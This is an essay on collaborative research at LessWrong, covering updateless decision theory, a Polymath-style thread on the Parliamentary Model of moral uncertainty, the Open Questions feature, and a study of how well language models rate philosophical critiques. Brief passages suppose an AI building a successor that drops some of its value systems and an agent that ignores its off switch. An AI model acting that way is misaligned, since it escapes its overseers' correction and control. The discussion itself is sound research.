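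A researcher who worked with Garrabrant replied that the aim was to clarify questions that arise for both ideal and practical agents. The researcher thought practical systems might come close enough to the criterion for many conclusions to carry over, but acknowledged that this was largely intuition. They had recently shared a post about two major obstacles to basing a decision theory on logical induction, but it attracted little discussion.

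The work has continued on a small scale. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents that use various forms of UDT would keep their properties over time. This matters for safety because an AI might modify itself or build a successor. But Demski had been involved since 2013, so the paper is better evidence that the work has lasted than that it has been widely adopted. FairBot has attracted more interest from outside the original group, perhaps because researchers were already studying program equilibrium and could add FairBot to that work.

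### From public posts to workshops

The table shows where the main steps took place. Most of the early dates come from Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*.

| Date | Step | Who | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Early form of updateless reasoning | Dai | Public mailing list |
| March 2009 | Counterfactual Mugging | Nesov | LessWrong |
| August 2009 | UDT | Dai | LessWrong |
| February 2010 | Choosing among complete policies | Dai | LessWrong |
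| August 2010 | Agents that decide by proof | Slepnev | Private mailing list, then LessWrong |
| December 2011 | Halting-oracle model | Slepnev and Nesov | Private mailing list and LessWrong |
| April 2013 | General theory of FairBot and similar programs | Barasz and five others | MIRI workshop |
| February 2016 | Logical induction | Garrabrant and Taylor, with colleagues | MIRI office |

About 16 people did most of this work, counting everyone who wrote the two main papers as well as Dai, Nesov, Slepnev, Demski and Gary Drescher, who contributed problems and a related theory. Many more helped. Dai's post drew several substantial exchanges in its first year of comments. Barasz and colleagues thank 15 people by name and also LessWrong's readers, and the logical induction team thanks 13 people and four groups.

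One early participant later recalled that Yudkowsky's writing had drawn a varied crowd to LessWrong, and that Newcomb's problem had led some of them into decision theory. In this account, when Yudkowsky stopped writing for a wide audience, fewer newcomers arrived and new ideas became scarce. The work grew more mathematical, and participation shrank to a core group at MIRI's workshops and on a specialist forum, where new posts often received no response. The participant regretted having contributed to this "professionalization".

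Others disagreed about the cause. In 2009 a single blog post could explain everything a reader needed to know about Newcomb's problem, but one commenter doubted that a single post could do the same for logical induction. The participant thought it could, but only with a lot of effort. He recalled that he and Dai had discussed a closely related problem in 2012, in threads with more than 40 comments each, and that a stranger had contributed a good idea.

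Fewer people took part as the work went on, probably at least partly because it had progressed. Anyone could work on the early questions because nobody had worked out the mathematics. Once somebody had, people needed to learn it before they could contribute, as in Polymath1.

### Could academics have done it?

Dai argued with another former contributor about whether the work had needed outsiders. Dai, who had proposed a digital currency called b-money in 1998, compared UDT to Bitcoin. He thought a few people outside universities had quickly found the right approach to digital cash, while academics had spent many years on it without success. He thought decision theorists were also going in the wrong direction. They defended causal decision theory partly because it takes both boxes, so anyone who built on their work inherited the mistake. Dai doubted that Yudkowsky would have been unusually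 productive or started a forum for amateurs if he had become an academic.

The other contributor pointed out that most of the prerequisites for both Bitcoin and UDT came from academia. Academics had also invented the Absent-Minded Driver, a puzzle about forgetful agents that LessWrong discussed at length. He thought a field needed outsiders for certain steps, while academics could do the work before and after them. LessWrong had taken one such step but had failed to interest academics, so progress had stalled.

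Dai at first objected that outsiders were doing the later steps too, then agreed that this explanation was more plausible than his own. But he argued that academics who can't take a step themselves may also be unable to recognise that somebody else has taken it. Yudkowsky had worked with someone to put his theory into an acceptable academic form, but they hadn't succeeded. The other contributor asked whether anyone had actually submitted it for peer review. Dai didn't know, but said that submitting a paper takes a lot of effort and might not attract the people who could build on it.

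They also disagreed about what to do next. The other contributor recommended joining the academic conversation on its own terms, as he had done at a conference in Cambridge. Dai replied that, two years after the conference, he could find no academics who had taken up the ideas presented there. He also worried that outsiders who imitated academia might lose whatever had let them take the step.

There is some evidence for each of them. According to Rice's notes, David Gauthier advocated choosing whole policies in 1994, and three philosophers applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010. So academics were closer to UDT than Dai's account suggests. But it was a few people on a forum who, within about two years, turned the idea into a research programme about programs that reason about their own code.

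### Philosophers' objections

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented a related theory, functional decision theory, in a paper for a wider audience. They argued that we should judge a way of choosing by how well it works out for the agent, and that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem do better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this standard in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers a version of the problem with transparent boxes, where you can see the million dollars before you choose. Taking both boxes then guarantees you $1,000 more. People who take only one usually end up richer, but Schwarz argues that this is because the predictor rewards irrational people.

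William MacAskill, another philosopher, posted a more extreme case on LessWrong in 2019. You can take the left box for free or pay $100 to take the right one. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if she expected you to take the right one. You can see that there is a bomb in the left box. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, and MacAskill considers this plainly wrong.

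Defenders reply that an agent with this policy will almost never see a bomb, so the policy, judged in advance, saves $100 nearly every time at a negligible risk of death. MacAskill objects that the agent is no longer choosing in advance, because the bomb is already in front of it. Counterfactual Mugging raises the same question with only $100 at stake.

The LessWrong group made progress partly because its members mostly agreed that a good theory should recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and paying in Counterfactual Mugging. This gave them something close to a shared method, since they could test a proposal by checking what it recommended. Philosophers who reject those recommendations can accept every theorem about FairBot and still deny that anyone has learned how to choose rationally.

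Some of the people who developed UDT had doubts too. One complained that functional decision theory had dropped Dai's 2010 improvement and gone back to choosing single actions. Another thought UDT was the wrong way to coordinate copies of an agent, because the copies may have different amounts of computing power and no longer reason identically. Programs that cooperate only with identical code have a similar weakness.

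In 2023 Dai himself posted *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting the work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. In one of his puzzles, most agents in a population follow UDT, a few follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which are which. Suppose nine UDT agents and one causal agent meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. The UDT agents do best as a group by cooperating, which gives each an average of about 1.8 points. The causal agent defects and gets 3, so causal decision theory wins if theories are judged by how well things work out for the agent.

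Selfishness is another puzzle for UDT, which ranks whole histories of the world without giving special weight to the agent making the choice. But most people care especially about themselves. Someone about to be copied might want both copies to share their money equally, while each copy would later prefer to keep what it has. Dai didn't know what a theory should recommend to people with such values, and by then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

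## The Parliamentary Model thread, a Polymath attempt in philosophy

In 2014 Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, asked LessWrong to try a planned collaboration, which the members who developed updateless decision theory had done without. His post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, invited readers to work on a problem in moral philosophy by the method Gowers had devised for mathematics. Nobody had stated the problem precisely, so the participants would have to do that first. Kalai had asked that January whether a Polymath could develop a theory instead of proving a conjecture, and Dewey's thread was a small trial of that idea.

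### A parliament of moral theories

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident in egoism, the view that you should pursue your own interests, and 10 per cent confident in total utilitarianism, the view that you should maximise everyone's total happiness. If you always follow the more likely theory, you ignore utilitarianism even when a choice matters a great deal by utilitarian standards and very little by egoist ones.

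You could instead score each action under both theories and average the scores, weighted by your confidence in each theory, but this requires a common scale. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an action that adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2. Someone who is unsure whether the total or the average matters can't weigh the gain against the loss without knowing how much total happiness is worth one unit of average happiness.

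Bostrom and his colleague Toby Ord proposed the Parliamentary Model. You imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. In the example, a parliament of 100 would have 90 egoists and 10 utilitarians. The utilitarians could give up their influence on most questions in exchange for more influence on the few that matter most to them. You might then live selfishly but donate part of your income to research on preventing human extinction.

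If the delegates knew that the majority wins, the egoists would have no reason to offer anything. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that a lottery decides, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. Even a bloc of 51 then expects a 49 per cent chance of losing. If its members value winning at 100 points and losing at 0, they should accept any compromise worth more than 51 points to them. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes always wins, so you never have to act on an unlikely draw.

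Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor". He and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. They wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates, but had not fully specified what that meant.

### What Dewey asked for

Dewey quoted the Polymath rules on keeping comments small and thinking in public, and suggested three questions:

- What properties should the model have?
- By what exact procedure should the delegates negotiate?
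- Can anyone prove that a formal version is better than some other way of handling moral uncertainty?

The thread attracted about 70 comments, far fewer than Polymath1 received in its first week. Commenters credited only four other participants by name (badger, ESRogs, gjm and owencb), so the core group was probably small. The user owencb was Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was already writing a paper on moral uncertainty with Ord and William MacAskill.

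Some of the discussion went much as Dewey had hoped. One commenter described a parliament that faces a single decision, perhaps because you are on your deathbed. Option A is slightly better than option B according to a theory with 51 delegates, but vastly worse according to a theory with 49. The minority has nothing to trade, so A wins, which seemed wrong. Somebody replied that the delegates should negotiate before they learn which decisions they will face. The 49 could then trade their votes on lesser matters for a promise of support in cases like this one.

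Cotton-Barratt supported that reply with an argument of his own. Take three equally likely theories that rank three options differently:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | B | C |
| Theory 2 | B | C | A |
| Theory 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If they negotiate only after they know which two options are available, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

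Other discussions lost direction. ESRogs described a parliament of 100 members who vote on ten bills in a fixed order and know how much each bill matters to every member. ESRogs planned to study negotiating strategies next if the others agreed with the description, but they suggested changes instead. One wanted to begin with two members and two bills, and another wanted all the votes to take place at once. A third pointed out that bills can depend on each other. For example, a member who wants to eat cows but not people will change sides on "we shouldn't eat people" if the parliament has just decided that cows are people. One reader sketched a way to trade votes, but nobody went on to analyse the original description.

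### When delegates split their votes

Dewey also copied in an objection that a reader called Harras had made to Bostrom's original post. It concerns the secret that the option with the most votes wins.

Suppose you must decide what to do with some money. Ten versions of utilitarianism have nine delegates each, and each version has a different favourite charity. Its delegates value that charity at 100 points, any other charity at 99, and keeping the money at 0. The remaining ten delegates are egoists who want you to keep the money. The table shows the choice facing one group of nine when the other groups vote for their own favourites.

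| What the group does | What it expects from a lottery | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for its own charity | 9% × 100 + 81% × 99 = 89.19 points | Egoists win with 10 votes: 0 points |
| Joins another group | 90% × 99 = 89.10 points | That charity wins with 18 votes: 99 points |

Joining forces appears to lose the group 0.09 points and leave the egoists' chance at 10 per cent. Each of the ten groups therefore votes for its own charity, and you keep the money even though you are 90 per cent sure you should give it away.

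The utilitarians would join forces at once if they knew the real rule, but without knowing it they have no reason to. If the delegates did know it, any bloc of 51 would realize that it could ignore everybody else and would have no reason to compromise with a minority, which is what Bostrom and Ord wanted to avoid.

Commenters replied that the voting rule was at fault. If the parliament compares two options at a time, every charity beats keeping the money by 90 votes to 10. Approval voting, which lets delegates support several options, would also work if the utilitarians approved of all ten charities. Another commenter proposed eliminating options in successive rounds, with delegates forgetting each round before the next.

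These rules prevent the split, but comparing options in pairs can produce a cycle like the one in Cotton-Barratt's example. Another commenter brought up Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, and advised the group to decide early which condition to give up. People suggested different ones, and the group never decided.

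### From voting to bargaining

One participant suggested replacing the votes with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool of game theory. Each party scores the possible outcomes on its own scale. The disagreement point is the set of scores the parties would get without a deal, and the solution is the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point. The parties don't need a common scale, because multiplying all of one party's scores by ten would make every product ten times as large without changing which outcome has the largest product.

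It isn't obvious what "without a deal" means for moral theories. One participant proposed defining it as a lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to your confidence in that theory. The other suggestions were the worst outcome for each theory and the life of a typical, fairly decent person.

The participants also disagreed about whether a more likely theory should get extra weight in the product, given that the lottery already favours it. One participant compared two methods for theories held with 90 and 10 per cent confidence, where the possible pairs of scores (x, y) satisfied x² + y² ≤ 1.

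| Method | Answer in the thread | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the lottery, at (0.9, 0.1), with equal weights | (0.95, 0.28) | (0.96, 0.29) |
| Start from (0, 0), with weights of 9 and 1 | (0.98, 0.16) | (0.95, 0.32) |

Starting from the lottery is worse for the less likely theory, not better as the commenter concluded. With weights of 9 and 1, the solution maximises x⁹y, which gives x² = 0.9 and y² = 0.1. No reply corrected the error, although a reader could have found it with a calculator. Participants later found a reason for the weights. If nine delegates represent one theory and one delegate represents the other, the product for all ten includes the first theory's gain nine times, which is the same as giving it a weight of 9.

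The thread's clearest result came from Cotton-Barratt, who tested another reader's suspicion that the parliament was just a complicated way of putting the theories on a common scale and averaging them. He supposed that you will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under Theory 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
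| Score under Theory 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The theories mirror each other, so any fair scale must treat them alike. If you are two-thirds confident in Theory 1, the weighted average is clearly higher for A than for B but the same for C and D.

The bargainers reach a different answer. Without a deal, the lottery gives Theory 1 an expected score of 1 and Theory 2 a score of ½. If the delegates agree to choose A over B every time, and C over D with probability y, the expected scores become 1 + y/2 for Theory 1 and 1 − y for Theory 2, so their gains are y/2 and ½ − y. The product of these gains is largest when y is ¼, so the delegates choose D three times out of four. If your confidence in Theory 1 rises slightly, averaging always selects C, while the bargainers still mostly select D. A reader who had agreed with the suspicion then withdrew their agreement.

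A member of a workshop group in Boston raised a problem closer to AI alignment. Suppose an AI decides by a vote among several value systems and is about to build a more powerful successor. The value systems that hold a majority of the votes can vote for a successor that leaves out the rest. The group had tried several voting rules, but none reliably prevented this, and the thread did not solve the problem either.

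Nobody wrote a summary or combined the pieces into a formal model. In September 2019 a member of another forum was still asking whether anyone had discussed moral parliaments thoroughly.

### What small teams did later

A month before that question, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had worked out the Nash version in detail. In their model, you choose the option that maximises

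(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

where u₁ is the option's score under the first theory, d₁ is that theory's score at the disagreement point, and p₁ is your confidence in the theory.

They found that the answer can depend on how you divide up your decisions. For example, Jenny is equally confident in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory, and has two choices to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. The pairs of numbers are the scores under the two theories, with the utilitarian score first.

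| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Donate to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each under the model, and both theories get an average score of 0. If she treats them as one decision, she lets two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories. This is the deathbed problem from the thread again, because delegates can't trade with only one issue. Nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime together, and any smaller grouping is arbitrary.

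Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also objected to how the model handles a donor torn between two causes. The donor may want to split the money, and the model allows this, but it treats tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner as equally good. The donor would probably disagree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that at least one version of averaging was better, but by the time a journal published the work in 2023, they called the comparison an open question.

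*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) is more favourable to the model and keeps the voting. Newberry and Ord recommend proportional chances voting, the lottery Bostrom described, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. As in Bostrom's version, the delegates believe the lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

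In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie, because she would enjoy it most. The other sixty oppose pork, and ten of them strongly oppose the clams too. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it. They are judging what the delegates would plausibly do, because the example doesn't specify how strongly each group feels.

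They consider circular preferences a major problem, and illustrate it with the same three rankings Cotton-Barratt used. These are the standard example in voting theory, so they may not have come from him. They don't discuss Harras's objection, which still applies to their proposal. They criticise the rule of following your favourite theory because, if you divide 90 per cent confidence equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, a 10 per cent confidence in egoism wins. They say the parliament avoids this because the utilitarian delegates can all vote the same way. That works if the ten versions favour the same option, but if each favours a slightly different one, the egoists can win by 10 votes to 9, as in the charities example.

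Neither paper credits Dewey's thread. Newberry and Ord cite Bostrom's 2009 post. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored the use of bargaining theory for moral uncertainty, and a footnote credits Cotton-Barratt with the idea of trying Nash's solution. Yet Cotton-Barratt had used that solution in the thread, where he noted that it had come up in another part of the discussion. The thread also contains the weights and all three disagreement points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest. He may have had the idea earlier, and anyone who knows bargaining theory could have thought of the same options. Still, readers couldn't learn from the paper that the discussion had taken place, whereas Tao explained in his paper on the Erdős discrepancy problem what came from Polymath5.

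Plant (2022) repeated the omission in *Wheeling and dealing*, writing that only Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had so far discussed this kind of internal bargaining. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) later developed another version in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, which defends a method meant to respect the intuition that you should divide your resources in proportion to your confidence in each theory.

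### Why the thread may have stalled

The participants had no agreed test of success. One of them pointed out that a formula for scoring the parliament's decisions would already amount to a solution, and suggested writing several precise versions of the problem, choosing the one that best fitted people's intuitions, and only then looking for an algorithm. Nobody took up the plan. The academics had no agreed test either, and they reached different verdicts on the parliamentary approach, but they still finished their papers. The lack of a test therefore doesn't fully explain why the thread produced nothing comparable.

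Dewey may also have needed to lead more actively. Nobody summarised and directed the discussion as Gowers and Tao had done in Polymath1, and ESRogs waited for approval that never clearly came. But with only about 70 comments, there may have been too little activity to lead.

Time could have mattered as much. Cotton-Barratt suggested the idea for the 2019 paper, then Hilary Greaves led the rest of the investigation and wrote it up. Dewey had hoped to avoid having one person go away and return with a complete solution, but sustained work by one or two people eventually produced a formal model. Alternatively, the problem may be so hard that even a well-led thread with more time might have stalled. Philosophers were still proposing new versions of the bargaining approach in 2025.

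One thread isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because it had no agreed test, little leadership and little sustained work, and the problem it addressed remains unsolved. A second attempt at the same question with a committed organiser would at least show how much difference leadership could make.

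## LessWrong's Open Questions feature and how forums judge conceptual work

Four years after Dewey's experimental thread, LessWrong's team built a permanent feature with a similar aim. Open Questions, or Q&A, went live on 7 December 2018. It let users post a question instead of an essay, and it kept answers separate from general comments. The team hoped researchers would break off pieces of large problems for volunteers to work on.

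*Upcoming* (2018) described the LessWrong team's plans for Open Questions. The team wanted answers as rigorous as MathOverflow's, but to less clearly defined questions, where progress might mean finding a better question or breaking the original into smaller ones. The asker would mark the answer that best fitted what they had meant.

A team member wrote in the comments that famous open problems had helped organise research in mathematics and the sciences. He wanted each important question to have a lasting page that collected everyone's progress on it. He also thought LessWrong voters undervalued questions, because readers tend to upvote posts that tell them something new, which questions rarely do. With a separate format, voters could consider whether they wanted to know the answer.

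One reader suggested a tree of subquestions, with the sum (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) + 6 × 7 as an example. One user notices that 2 + 3 is 5 and asks what 4 + 5 and 6 × 7 are. Others answer 9 and 42, someone else multiplies 5 by 9, and the last step is to add 45 and 42. Other users can split the same sum differently. The sum is easy to decompose because everyone knows how the parts combine into an answer, which nobody yet knows for corrigibility. A team member liked the general idea but was unsure how the details would work.

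### The first three months

Ruben Bloom, who posts as Ruby, reviewed the feature in March 2019, during a trial period with the LessWrong team. In *Review of Q&A* (Ruby, 2019), he counted 94 questions and 191 answers in 94 days. Fifty-nine people had asked questions, 117 had answered them, and 226 had taken part in some way. He also grouped the questions into rough types.

| Type of question, most common first | Example, paraphrased |
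|---|---|
| Recommendations and personal experience | Can you hire academics by the hour? |
| Personal advice | How can I improve my English pronunciation? |
| Concepts and theories | What does intellectual honesty consist of? |
| Opinions | How does OpenAI's language model affect forecasts of AI progress? |
| Help with studying a topic | What are some concrete problems about logical counterfactuals? |
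| Reviews of existing evidence | Do anti-malaria charities destroy the local anti-malaria industry? |
| Open research | When can a bookmaker exploit someone who follows causal decision theory? |

People could answer the common types of questions in one sitting from what they already knew, often without opening another browser tab. Only about ten of the 94 questions were the kind of research question the team had hoped for, and LessWrong's staff and their friends had asked about half of those.

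People used LessWrong's Open Questions feature mostly for things they already did on Facebook or Quora. MathOverflow also relies on people who happen to know the answer, but its askers usually need that answer for their research.

Ruby's categories were rough, three months is a short trial, and he was writing only for himself. But he still held much the same view in late 2020. Full-time researchers at places like MIRI were not posting questions that others then spent days, weeks or months answering.

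### Why researchers kept their questions to themselves

Ruby first noted that the team was asking people to do something new and laborious through a feature that looked familiar and easy. The feature resembled Quora, so people treated it the same way.

Money might persuade volunteers to do more, but a bounty is an uncertain reward. If you think you have a one in five chance of winning $1,000, your expected payment is about $200, and you may end up with nothing. Ruby compared this with Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Kaggle scores entries objectively, and taking part can help people's careers even if they don't win. A volunteer who reviews the literature for a stranger gets neither an objective score nor a career benefit.

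The asker then has to decide whether to trust the result. Someone can check a mathematical argument, but checking a literature review may require repeating much of the work. One reader who had posted several questions disagreed, and thought he could easily tell whether somebody had done a competent job. That may be true when the asker understands the question well, but someone who needs an answer for an important decision in an unfamiliar subject would find it harder to judge.

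Researchers also may not have a separate question to hand over. One told Ruby that he would like somebody to become an expert on a topic so that he could ask them lots of questions. An answer to one subquestion would be of limited use to him. Volunteers also need the asker's time, both to find out what the asker meant and to show partial results. If several people work on the question at once, they all need that time.

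Finally, askers and answerers wait for each other. Researchers won't spend hours writing up a difficult question unless they expect a good answer, and people who could answer it won't keep visiting a site where most questions are about things like pronunciation.

After interviewing more researchers, Ruby concluded that context was one of the biggest obstacles. The asker has to explain why a question matters, what kind of answer would help and how to look for one. For example, a researcher who wants a definition of "manipulation" for a corrigible agent would have to explain the off switch, why indifference isn't enough and which definitions have already failed. At best, the asker has to describe much of their project, and at worst a volunteer has to study for months or years. Gowers had found the same difficulty in Polymath1.

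Another LessWrong user thought that rewards were the smaller problem and that the hard part was finding pieces of research that smart, interested people could do without already being involved in the project. If the team managed that, he thought, paying for the work would be much easier. Ruby's conclusion about context supports this view.

In March 2019 Ruby suggested one of his two remedies, a paid marketplace where researchers would choose someone from a list of profiles and agree on a fee. This would remove the uncertainty about payment and let researchers judge people's past work before trusting them and keep sensitive questions private. But he acknowledged that a marketplace would have the same problem as Q&A if intellectual work is hard to divide into separate tasks.

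By November 2020 he preferred what he called research agendas. A very small group would commit to working hard on an agenda and write down its open questions and their planned methods. They would share context by studying and talking to each other at length. Outsiders could read the agenda and might join.

This gives up much of the original hope that many people would each contribute a little. It is also closer to how logical induction and the formal model of the moral parliament were developed.

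### Do open problems create paradigms?

The research agendas idea came up in an exchange with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Wentworth (2020) argued in *Open Problems Create Paradigms* that a well-presented open problem can provide most of what is needed to start a paradigm. It makes clear what to solve and why solving it is valuable and difficult, and it gives newcomers somewhere to start. It also creates a reward, because everyone will admire whoever solves it.

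The most demanding requirement is the definition. By Wentworth's standard, anyone who understands the problem should be able to recognise a solution. As a test, he imagines asking each of 50 researchers whether a proposed solution solves the problem. Any correct proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem would pass. His own example of a problem that would probably fail was embedded agency, the study of agents that, like Slepnev's programs, are part of the world they reason about. In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant had published a series of posts explaining the subject, which Wentworth thought had brought researchers much closer to agreement, though not all the way.

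The reward depends on publicity as well as on the problem itself, because people admire a solution only if they already know that the problem was important and hard. Wentworth warned that problems that are easy to explain will therefore attract more status than valuable ones that take a long time to understand. He suggested that agreeing on a general framework for identifying important problems and recognising solutions might let people admire a solution without understanding the details. He also made the testable prediction that a good writer with a large audience and a good set of open problems should be able to create a new field from nothing.

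Ruby, whom Wentworth credits with at least half of the idea, thought this made it sound too easy. He pointed out that Kuhn's paradigms began with achievements striking enough to draw people away from their existing work. He also gave more weight to shared methods. Two people can agree on a question and still reject each other's answers because they disagree about how to answer it.

Another commenter objected to the order of events, arguing that a new paradigm is created by solving an important problem, though stating the problem prepares for it. Such a problem stays open because existing concepts and methods can't solve it, so a solution has to introduce new ones, which become the paradigm if people accept them. A solution can still fail to create a paradigm if its methods don't help with anything else, which was this commenter's impression of logical induction.

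The Erdős discrepancy problem fits the commenter's account fairly well. Erdős had given a precise statement of it decades earlier, but the methods used to solve it came from Polymath5 and new work in number theory.

Wentworth himself doesn't think alignment has reached this stage. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recounts a conversation in which a researcher called John, apparently Wentworth, said the field has no good paradigm. He said natural abstraction, a programme that studies whether different minds arrive at the same high-level concepts, wasn't the right paradigm either, but would probably lead to a better one. He guessed the right one was "maybe 3" paradigms away.

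### How the forums sort good work from bad

Without Wentworth's 50 agreeing researchers, a forum needs another way to direct attention. LessWrong relies mainly on votes, known as karma. Votes from users with more karma count for more, so people whose past writing was popular have more say over what others see. Since 2022, readers have also been able to vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. This is useful for conceptual work because readers can reward a strong objection without accepting its conclusion.

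The Alignment Forum also restricts who can post. Its members can promote comments from LessWrong, so an outsider's good objection can reach the specialist site if a member notices it. The restriction keeps out a lot of poor work, but it lets a fairly small group decide what counts as a contribution.

Most votes on a post arrive in the first few days, before anyone has had time to build on it. LessWrong introduced a yearly review in December 2019 to correct for this. Users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote again. The first review covered 2018, and the opening post of the embedded agency series ranked near the top. This is some evidence that researchers still valued the series a year later, but the voters came from the same community that had liked it originally.

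In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried something closer to peer review. They asked Alignment Forum readers which posts deserved a thorough review, then published long assessments of a few, including a research agenda by Demski. Such reviews take far more work than a vote, and three volunteers could cover only a tiny share of the forum's posts.

No published study seems to have tested whether highly rated alignment posts hold up better than others, and the indirect evidence is mixed. On MathOverflow, votes correlated with both authors' reputations and their publication records. The paid workers choosing a job candidate voted for conclusions more than evidence. The LessWrong team has also observed that votes reward novelty, so voting may undervalue a careful correction of an old definition that teaches most readers nothing new.

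Some people also worry that such forums become insular. One commenter on Wentworth's post warned that communities formed around a shared method can end up with the same blind spots. He compared methods to data formats that researchers design to suit their problem. If they are short of time, they start to reject anything in a different format. They may have a good reason each time and still miss something important. Weighted votes could make this worse, because newcomers with an unfamiliar approach have the least influence.

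One reply is that a field can't have a paradigm without shared methods, so some narrowing is part of what people want. Ruby's answer was to have different paradigms for different problems, since forecasting technology and designing a safe AI require different skills. The forums are also easier to enter than most academic fields, because anyone can comment on LessWrong. Joining academia wouldn't necessarily prevent blind spots, as Dai argued about decision theorists.

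### Why careful readers still disagree

Carlsmith gives a more basic reason why any of these systems would struggle. People can easily judge some research by a number that should go up, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Conceptual research has no such number, experiment or proof to check against, so the people judging it never find out whether they were right.

You can evaluate a piece of work by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. A physicist might judge a string theory textbook by reading its arguments, while most people would have to rely on its authors' reputations and on peer review. Karma and restricted membership are mostly ways of judging the process. They let readers trust an author whose argument they can't fully check, but they help little when the author is unknown, or is established but mistaken.

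Carlsmith notes that researchers disagree even about which existing alignment work is good, so if someone promises research as good as a top expert's, we can fairly ask which expert's opinion they have in mind. He is somewhat more hopeful about analytic philosophy, where people often agree that an argument is new or an objection is strong even when they disagree on the big questions. But he considers the remaining disagreement a reason for pessimism.

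Mistakes may also be more serious in alignment. A company that misjudges an idea for making a model more capable can try again after a failed training run, but researchers who misjudge the argument that a powerful system is safe might not get another try. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to measure something else, such as its honesty, and then face the conceptual problem of deciding how much that reveals about whether it would cause harm.

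Carlsmith would start by automating empirical research and use it to improve people's judgement of conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who fail to notice them, and test whether an AI assistant helps. Because the researchers know where the mistakes are, they can count how many people find them. But this tests only mistakes that somebody knows how to make on purpose, and an error that misleads a whole field may be different.

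### Can AI models judge an argument?

If models could judge conceptual work well, they might remove much of this difficulty for the forums. A model could read every post, including the unpopular ones, without needing the author to explain the context twice. In 2025, Carlsmith already considered the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) reasoned that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. For example, if Alice defends utilitarianism only for cases with finite amounts of happiness, an objection about infinite amounts is nearly irrelevant, whatever you think of utilitarianism. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, they collected 951 critiques of 442 short arguments on subjects including AI safety and decision theory. Human raters scored each critique on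 criteria such as how central its target was to the argument and how successfully it attacked that target.

One argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what she believes. Another correctly objects to the second premise, because saying that all her moral beliefs are true is itself a moral claim. Three human raters gave the first critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05, and the second between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and praised it for finding the hidden "ought".

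Cooper and colleagues compared models by how often each one preferred the worse of two critiques of the same argument, counting a mistake more heavily if the human scores were far apart. A perfect judge would score 0, and random guessing scored 0.173. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.080, while a version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.158. Newer and larger models generally did better.

Giving a model time to reason first made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't carry over. These models are from 2025, so later ones may not have this problem.

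The test has other limits. Cooper rated nearly every critique, and most of the other raters covered only a small share, so a model's score largely measures agreement with one person. Model-written critiques were mostly weak, while the team's long ones were almost always strong, so a model could do well partly by recognising the style. Still, the dataset shows a way to get more information from human judges than a forum vote provides, since a post with a score of 40 could contain a minor point that is certainly right or a major one that is probably wrong.

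### Definitions and counterexamples

Much conceptual work consists of proposing a definition, finding a case it gets wrong and fixing the definition. If someone defines a bachelor as an unmarried man, you can ask about the Pope, and they might add that a bachelor must be free to marry. The agent that ignores a loose wire is the same kind of counterexample for definitions of corrigibility.

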